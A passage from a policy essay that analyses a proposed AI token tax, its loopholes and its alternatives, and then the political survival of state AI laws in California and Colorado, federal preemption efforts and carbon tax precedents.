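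Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the reports in three stages. The cloud company first compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. As a last resort, the developer must give outside auditors access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two stages are still unsolved technical problems, so for now the government would need the third, which is the most intrusive.

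The problem may be smaller than this suggests, because their tax is a percentage of what the customer pays, so a tax inspector could mostly rely on invoices. If a hospital pays $10,000, a 3% tax is $300, whether the developer counts one billion tokens or two. Token counts matter mainly when the AI has no separate price, as with free chatbots and AI features inside other products.

### Four ways to avoid the tax

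A company can avoid buying tokens by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own chips. According to Casar's office, H.R. 10044 would tax a company that does this if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This would be hard to enforce. If a call center dismisses 50 of its 200 workers after installing a model, it is fairly clear that the model reduced workforce costs. If it keeps all 200 and handles twice as many calls, officials would have to decide whether it had reduced its workforce costs or just grown.

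Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosting as another unsolved problem. They suggest researching an international register of advanced chips and ways to monitor how companies use those chips. Such a system would impose costs on every owner of advanced chips, including universities, which seems excessive for collecting a tax of 2% or 3%. Self-hosting can also make AI less safe, because the developer can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer.

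The second way to avoid the tax is to buy from abroad. A point-of-sale tax legally covers foreign sellers, but collecting it from those with no American assets would be as hard as collecting fines or damages from them. In these cases, the government could make business customers pay the tax themselves, since it can audit their accounts. It would have little chance of collecting from individuals.

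A company can also bundle AI with other products. Suppose a $30 office subscription includes an AI assistant, and the seller attributes only $1 of the price to AI. A 3% tax on that revenue would be three cents. If the subscriber uses $10 worth of tokens, the tax under the bill's token measure would be 20 cents, so the token measure seems to close the loophole.

Measuring tokens as well as revenue does not completely close the bundling loophole, because a company pays only the larger of the two annual totals. Suppose it sells $1 billion of tokens directly and gives away another $300 million worth in bundles, for which it reports no AI revenue. It would owe $30 million based on revenue and $26 million based on tokens, so it would pay $30 million, the same as without the bundles. In this example, it could include up to $500 million of tokens in bundles without paying extra tax. Congress could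 fix this by applying the two measures to each product separately, though that would increase paperwork.

The fourth method is to redefine the token. In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from gaming the system this way. Taxing value instead of quantity helps even more. If a developer puts twice as much text into each token and doubles the price per token, a tax on value stays the same, while a fixed charge per million tokens raises half as much.

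H.R. 10044 would tax a percentage of the price, so the tax would fall as token prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, which puts the recent drop in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year, warns that a fixed tax could become confiscatory. A fixed charge of 20 cents per million tokens is 2% of a $10 price but 40% of a 50-cent price.

### Other things to tax

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on the computing used to run a model. If a developer produces the same answer with half the computation, a computing tax falls by half even though the answer is just as valuable. They say the token tax would stay the same, but this is true only if the price of the answer doesn't change. If competition cuts the price by half, a percentage tax on tokens also falls by half.

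In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the economists Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its cost can spread through the economy because businesses use AI to produce other goods and services. They add that a tax cannot both slow AI down a lot and raise a lot of money, since a large fall in use leaves little to tax.

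Casar wants the tax in H.R. 10044 to slow job losses and pay for new jobs, but its starting rates would mostly raise money and do very little to slow job losses. Suppose an employer can replace a worker who costs $60,000 a year with $15,000 worth of tokens. A 3% tax would reduce the saving from $45,000 to $44,550. The tax would have to be 300% to eliminate the saving.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI. The owners of AI companies would bear more of such a tax, at least at first, because a tax on profits gives a company less reason to raise its prices than a tax on each sale. A revenue tax can also exceed a company's profit, an objection the Cato Institute (2026) raises to a separate proposal to tax data centers. At a 3% rate, a company with $500 million in revenue and a $10 million profit would owe $15 million. If it could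 pass on 80% of the tax to customers, it would bear about $3 million, plus the profit on any lost sales.

However, a profit tax would raise nothing yet from some leading developers. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University and supported Casar's bill when it came out, groups the taxes by who would pay them. The token tax is among those that AI companies and their business customers would pay. Data center operators would pay other taxes, and employers would pay taxes on automation or layoffs.

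These labels describe who would pay initially, but two taxes with different payers can still raise prices for the same customers. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. If a chip and its cooling equipment use 1.4 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the tax adds 0.7% to the cost of computing. Unlike a token tax, the electricity tax would cover open-weight models running in large American data centers even if nobody sold their tokens, but it would miss models running abroad.

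### Taxing risk or taxing volume

A Pigouvian tax makes companies pay for the harm they cause to others. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that AI taxes should match the specific harms they are meant to address. A tax on the number or value of tokens matches the danger poorly. A million tokens of marketing copy might harm nobody, while a few thousand tokens of advice on making a weapon could help someone kill many people.

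The table compares two developers that each sell $100 million of tokens a year. The careful one spends $2 million on safeguards, which reduce the expected harm to others from $5 million to $1 million.

| | Careless developer | Careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards | $0 | $2 million |
| 3% tax on volume | $3 million | $3 million |
| Safeguards plus volume tax | $3 million | $5 million |
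| Tax equal to expected harm | $5 million | $1 million |
| Safeguards plus risk tax | $5 million | $3 million |

With a volume tax, the careless developer still saves $2 million by having no safeguards, just as it would without a tax. The tax makes AI safer only by reducing how much people use it. If it reduces use by 3%, the careless developer's expected harm falls by about $150,000. A tax on risk, by contrast, makes the safeguards worth buying.

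A token tax can discourage safety work. Some developers use a second model to check the first one's answers. If these checks increase the number of tokens processed by 20%, a tax on those tokens could also rise by 20%. H.R. 10044's revenue measure avoids this problem as long as the developer doesn't charge customers for the checks.

A risk tax also works on companies that could not pay for the damage from an accident. The judgment-proof firm in the earlier example would pay $10 million a year, the full harm it can expect to cause, instead of the $0.5 million it expects to pay under strict liability. The firm would then have to become safer, raise its prices or leave the market.

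Nobody can measure these risks precisely, but a government could use test results as a rough guide. For instance, it could tax sales at 1% for models that pass an outside safety evaluation and 5% for models that fail. A developer with $1 billion in annual sales would then save $40 million a year by passing. That would pay for a lot of safety work but, as with audits, it would also reward developers for finding a lenient evaluator.

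### Where the money goes

The final burden also depends on how the government spends the revenue. H.R. 10044 would put all of it into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to local governments, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people for work such as child care and house building. Up to 20% of the fund could go to job training each year.

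If taxable sales were $100 billion, a 3% tax would raise $3 billion. At $75,000 per job, including health coverage, this would pay for 40,000 jobs. Fewer people than that would gain work, since some of those hired would have found other jobs. If customers bore 80% of the tax and the cost were spread evenly over about 130 million American households, each would pay around $18 a year. A family that got a child care place would gain much more than it paid, but one that used none of the new services would lose the full amount.

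Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a critic who calls an AI excise tax regressive, meaning it would take a larger share of income from poorer people. Whether the whole policy is regressive also depends on how the government spends the revenue. If it divided the $3 billion equally, each household would get $23, and those that spent little on AI would gain. Casar rejects this approach and told the New York Times that he finds a small universal basic income "dystopic".

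The government could also give the money back to developers according to how safe their models are. In the example above, the two developers pay $6 million in volume tax between them. If the careful one got $5 million back and the careless one got $1 million, the careful developer would gain a net $2 million, enough to cover its safeguards, and the careless one would lose $2 million. The industry would pay no net tax, so customers would probably pay little.

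Faivre and Cen also see taxes as a way to fund regulators, which would need far less money than a jobs program. A tax of 0.1% on $100 billion in sales would raise $100 million, enough to employ 250 people at $400,000 each.

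## Which rules last: repeal, delay and federal preemption

Whether a rule lasts depends partly on how well the people who pay for it can organize. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize easily. Large groups whose members each have little at stake mostly don't, because each member can leave the work to others.

Suppose a rule would cost five developers $50 million each and save 50 million people $5 each, so the total cost equals the total benefit. A $2 million lobbying campaign would lower the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $1 to each person the rule protects, so few people would contribute.

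The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking whether the benefits are concentrated too. The AI examples in the table are illustrations that do not come from Wilson.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety duties for frontier developers |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client politics | A license that keeps out new rivals |
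| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Splitting liability between model makers and their business customers |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A small tax on all AI use that pays for public services |

The visibility of a cost also matters. Finkelstein (2009), in *E-ZTax*, studied American toll roads that switched to electronic collection, which lets drivers pay without noticing each toll. Tolls ended up 20% to 40% higher than they would have been if drivers had still stopped to pay.

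California, New York and Illinois have passed safety duties for frontier developers and kept them so far, while Colorado repealed a law whose costs fell on thousands of organizations. On Olson's theory, the duties for frontier developers should be hard to pass and easy to repeal, because a handful of rich companies pay for them.

### SB 1047 and its narrower successor

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

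| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

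SB 1047's largest fines applied to violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat of it. For a model with $500 million in computing costs, those fines would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm a16z all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after getting several of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The start-up investor Y Combinator organized a letter against an early version of the bill. More than 140 start-ups signed it, although hardly any of them could have afforded a $100 million training run.

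The start-ups had reason to worry about the bill even though it put no duties on them. It could have made developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and Meta might have responded by no longer giving its models away. A start-up that spends $50,000 a year running a free model, and had to buy $150,000 worth of tokens from a closed model instead, would see its costs rise by $100,000 a year because of a duty placed on Meta. Open-source developers also objected to the shutdown duty, which they could not carry out on downloaded copies. An amendment limited the duty to copies the developer controls, but many open-source developers stayed opposed.

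SB 53 drew much less opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI mainly asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. a16z acknowledged that the law made allowances for start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop models.

SB 53's lower costs and liabilities probably helped, but they can't fully explain why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, yet SB 53's expensive duties cover only the largest companies. The politics had also changed. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended transparency rules, and Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI.

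### Colorado's law, delayed and then replaced

Colorado's SB 205, enacted in May 2024, was meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The law required companies that made or used AI tools for these decisions to assess the tools, take steps to prevent discrimination, and explain adverse decisions. Each violation carried a fine of up to $20,000. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

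Within weeks of the passage of Colorado's AI law, Governor Jared Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Attempts to amend and postpone it failed in the regular session of 2025, so Polis put it on the agenda of a special session in August. Simon reports in *Colorado’s AI Act* that more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill.

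A tentative deal collapsed over liability. Rodriguez proposed making the developer and the user of an AI tool jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full damages from either, as under Europe's Product Liability Directive. Rodriguez said consumer groups, unions and some businesses had supported the compromise, but "big tech" rejected the liability provision (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025)). The Senate then voted 32–2 to move the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

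School groups, like technology companies, wanted more time. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that groups representing school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February. The state's budget director estimated that the law would cost the state itself $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said the cost could reach $6 million (Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*). The legislature heard this in a session it was holding mainly to close a budget gap of more than $750 million.

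The law lasted less than nine months after the special session, although Simon had called its survival a "stunning testament" to its resilience. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Later that month a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The attorney general, who was responsible for defending the law, had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to put the case on hold.

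Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May after final votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law never took effect.

SB 189 drops the duty to look for discrimination in advance. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must document their tools, and companies that use them must tell people when a tool is involved. After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe the tool's role. The person can then correct factual errors and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

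This shifts some of the work to the people the law protects. Suppose an employer's tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour of a recruiter's time at $40 an hour. The reviews cost $1,000, but would cost $10,000 if half the applicants asked. The employer saves money when applicants don't know their rights or give up. An applicant who sees only her own rejection also can't tell whether the tool treats women worse than men.

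The new law also limits how companies can shift costs by contract. It voids clauses that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory acts involving these tools, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A large vendor therefore can't make a small employer pay for the vendor's discrimination, though it can still charge a higher price.

SB 189 is almost identical to a draft from a working group that Polis convened on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation, according to the Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. But the group also included consumer advocates. Hospitals, educators and advocates for disabled people found the new law more workable than the old one. Rodriguez said, "Everybody lost and everybody won" (KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026)).

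Business groups have already asked for another delay. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). It also complained, reasonably, that the state had not estimated what its rules would cost businesses. The attorney general's office offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". As of 20 November, the start date was still 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

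### Why a few rich payers fought less than many small ones

The frontier laws probably survived because they cost the companies they regulate so little. In the earlier illustration, a safety framework costs a developer with $10 billion in revenue 0.04% of that revenue, and most of the companies already had one, so they had little reason to spend heavily on fighting the laws. The same companies fought SB 1047, which could have brought them fines in the tens of millions of dollars and a ban on releasing some models.

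Colorado's payers were numerous, which should have made them weak under Olson's theory. But employers, hospitals and school boards already had associations with lobbyists in Denver, so they did not have to organize from scratch. Many also expected high costs relative to their budgets. Unions and consumer groups supported job applicants, but most applicants will never know whether a biased tool rejected them.

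Europe followed a similar pattern this year. It postponed its rules for high-risk applications, which cover many small firms, and began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models, which cover few. The official reason for the delay was missing technical standards, so the distribution of costs may have had little influence on the decision.

These histories show that a law can be amended out of existence before anyone measures its costs, and that liability was a main point of conflict in both California and Colorado. They only suggest that applying a rule to many application makers and users shortens its life, because the laws also differ in age, content and legal risk. Discrimination law is a partisan issue in the United States in a way that preventing biological attacks is not, and that alone might explain why the Trump administration targeted Colorado first. The frontier laws have barely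 been tested, since California's is less than a year old and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028.

### Do differing state laws hurt small firms most?

A common argument for preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law, is that complying with many different laws burdens small companies more than large ones. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make this argument on behalf of a16z in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They write that large firms have hundreds of lawyers, while a start-up often has none.

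Suppose each state's law requires $20,000 of legal work. If ten states have different laws, a start-up with $2 million in revenue spends $200,000, or 10% of its revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.002%. One national law would cut the start-up's bill to $20,000.

Perault and Ramaswamy add that a small developer can't easily escape a state's rules by leaving, because others may still use its model there. The developer also has trouble passing the cost on, because many AI products are free and a start-up that raises its price may lose customers to a large rival that can cover the cost from other income.

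The Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce with other states, even when Congress has passed no relevant law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs. Producers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there, and they could pass at least some of the cost on to consumers. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI start-ups lack these options, so a court might strike down an otherwise similar state AI law. Their argument is untested, and they concede that judges might treat giving a product away as a business choice that the Constitution doesn't protect.

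The best reply to Perault and Ramaswamy is that the frontier laws exempt almost all small firms, so repealing them would save a typical start-up nothing directly. They wrote before New York adopted its $500 million revenue threshold, and some of their objections concern provisions dropped from the final law. Their argument applies much better to laws like Colorado's, which cover the makers and users of ordinary business tools, and to a California bill (AB 1018) that would have required outside audits of such tools.

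### The attempts to override the states

In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. An attempt to attach preemption to a defense bill later that year also failed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* notes that governors, state attorneys general and state legislators had opposed the moratorium. This fits the theory of concentrated costs, because state governments were the organized group that stood to lose.

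President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado’s algorithmic discrimination law*). A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it. The Justice Department's first intervention of this kind was in a lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. Colorado changed the law before the court decided anything, which shows that a lawsuit can help a law's opponents even without a ruling.

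In its second intervention, in August, the department backed xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

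Executive action can also start and end quickly. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models within weeks, after informal negotiations. Companies can't plan around rules like these, so they may bear costs that compliance budgets don't include.

The most detailed preemption proposal was the draft bill of 4 June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on the use of AI would have remained in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Similar federal duties would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state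 attorneys general could still have enforced those duties, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

This draft would have done little for the start-ups in a16z's argument. Most of the savings would have gone to the few large developers that the frontier laws cover, while a small company selling hiring tools in ten states would still have faced ten different laws on how those tools are used. Preempting those laws would help the small company more, but it would also remove protections for job applicants, tenants and borrowers.

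Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. If a new danger appeared in the second year, states could not respond with rules on model development, and potential victims would bear the risk until Congress acted or the three years ended. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

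The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of this draft, has been in committee since July and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. The three state frontier laws remain in force for now. Anthropic's October draft would override them, but the company has promised to revise it.

### Massachusetts and the companies' strategies

The leading developers disagree about what the states should do in the meantime. In July the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement that outside evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' frontier models at least every 120 days, in addition to a yearly compliance review. The state could not use the findings to halt development. Anthropic called the measure the country's clearest and strongest AI legislation, while OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that defend against cyberattacks (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI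 Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Google also opposes the measure.

If each review cost $2.5 million, like the audit in the Illinois example, three risk reviews and a compliance review would cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, so OpenAI is probably more concerned about delay than about the fees.

OpenAI wants other states to copy the Illinois law, which would give developers one moderate standard without action by Congress. Anthropic supports stricter state laws as long as there is no federal one. Its support could be sincere, and it could also make a federal law more attractive to Anthropic's rivals by making it more expensive for them to operate without one. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators unusual access, so the Massachusetts rule might cost it less than it would cost some competitors.

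Massachusetts's proposal to require independent AI evaluations may fail for reasons unrelated to its costs. It is part of a large economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators had not agreed by early December, and the bill will expire if both chambers don't pass a final version by 5 January (Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

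AI companies and their investors are also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic's employees have separately given more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts (Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

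Olson's theory would predict the first of these groups but not the second, which spends Anthropic's money to support rules that developers like Anthropic would have to follow. Anthropic may expect to gain from such rules or may simply believe in them. Nobody has shown that either side's money changed what happened to an AI law. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers increasingly see opposing the industry as a way to win votes, so heavy spending could backfire.

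### What happened to visible carbon taxes

No country has yet had a broad tax on AI usage to repeal. Carbon prices are the closest precedent because they also add a small cost to something almost everyone uses.

Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012. The law charged only a few hundred large emitters, but electricity companies passed the cost on. The government expected the scheme to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and provided A$10.10 a week in tax cuts and benefits. Tony Abbott nevertheless won the 2013 election on a promise to "axe the tax", and Parliament repealed it in July 2014. The higher electricity bills were more visible to households than the compensation.

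Canada's consumer carbon charge was even easier to see. By 2024 it had reached C$80 a tonne, which added almost 18 cents to a litre of gasoline. The government returned most of the money to households, but *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) found that many Canadians underestimated their rebates. Prime Minister Mark Carney ended the charge on 1 April 2025, during his first weeks in office, but kept the separate carbon price for industry.

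The best evidence that visibility matters comes from Canada, where the same government dropped the visible consumer carbon charge and kept the less visible industrial one. But the two charges also differed in other ways. Industrial emitters can't vote, and they pay only for emissions above a benchmark, so their average cost per tonne is much lower.

Hiding a charge from consumers may help it survive, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. The European Union's emissions trading system, which charges companies, has lasted since 2005, and in 2024 Washington State voters chose by 62% to 38% to keep a similar system. But Ontario's government canceled its trading system in 2018, after less than two years, and Sweden has kept a visible carbon tax since 1991.

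The token tax in H.R. 10044 would probably be less visible to consumers than Canada's charge. In the earlier example it cost the average household about $18 a year, while a Canadian family that burned 2,000 litres of gasoline paid about C$350 before its rebate. But business customers might see the tax as a separate line on their invoices, and the rate would rise with unemployment, when they could least afford it. The revenue would pay for jobs and child care, and the people who received them would have a strong reason to defend the tax. Australia and Canada gave money back to almost everyone, but few recipients fought to keep the tax.
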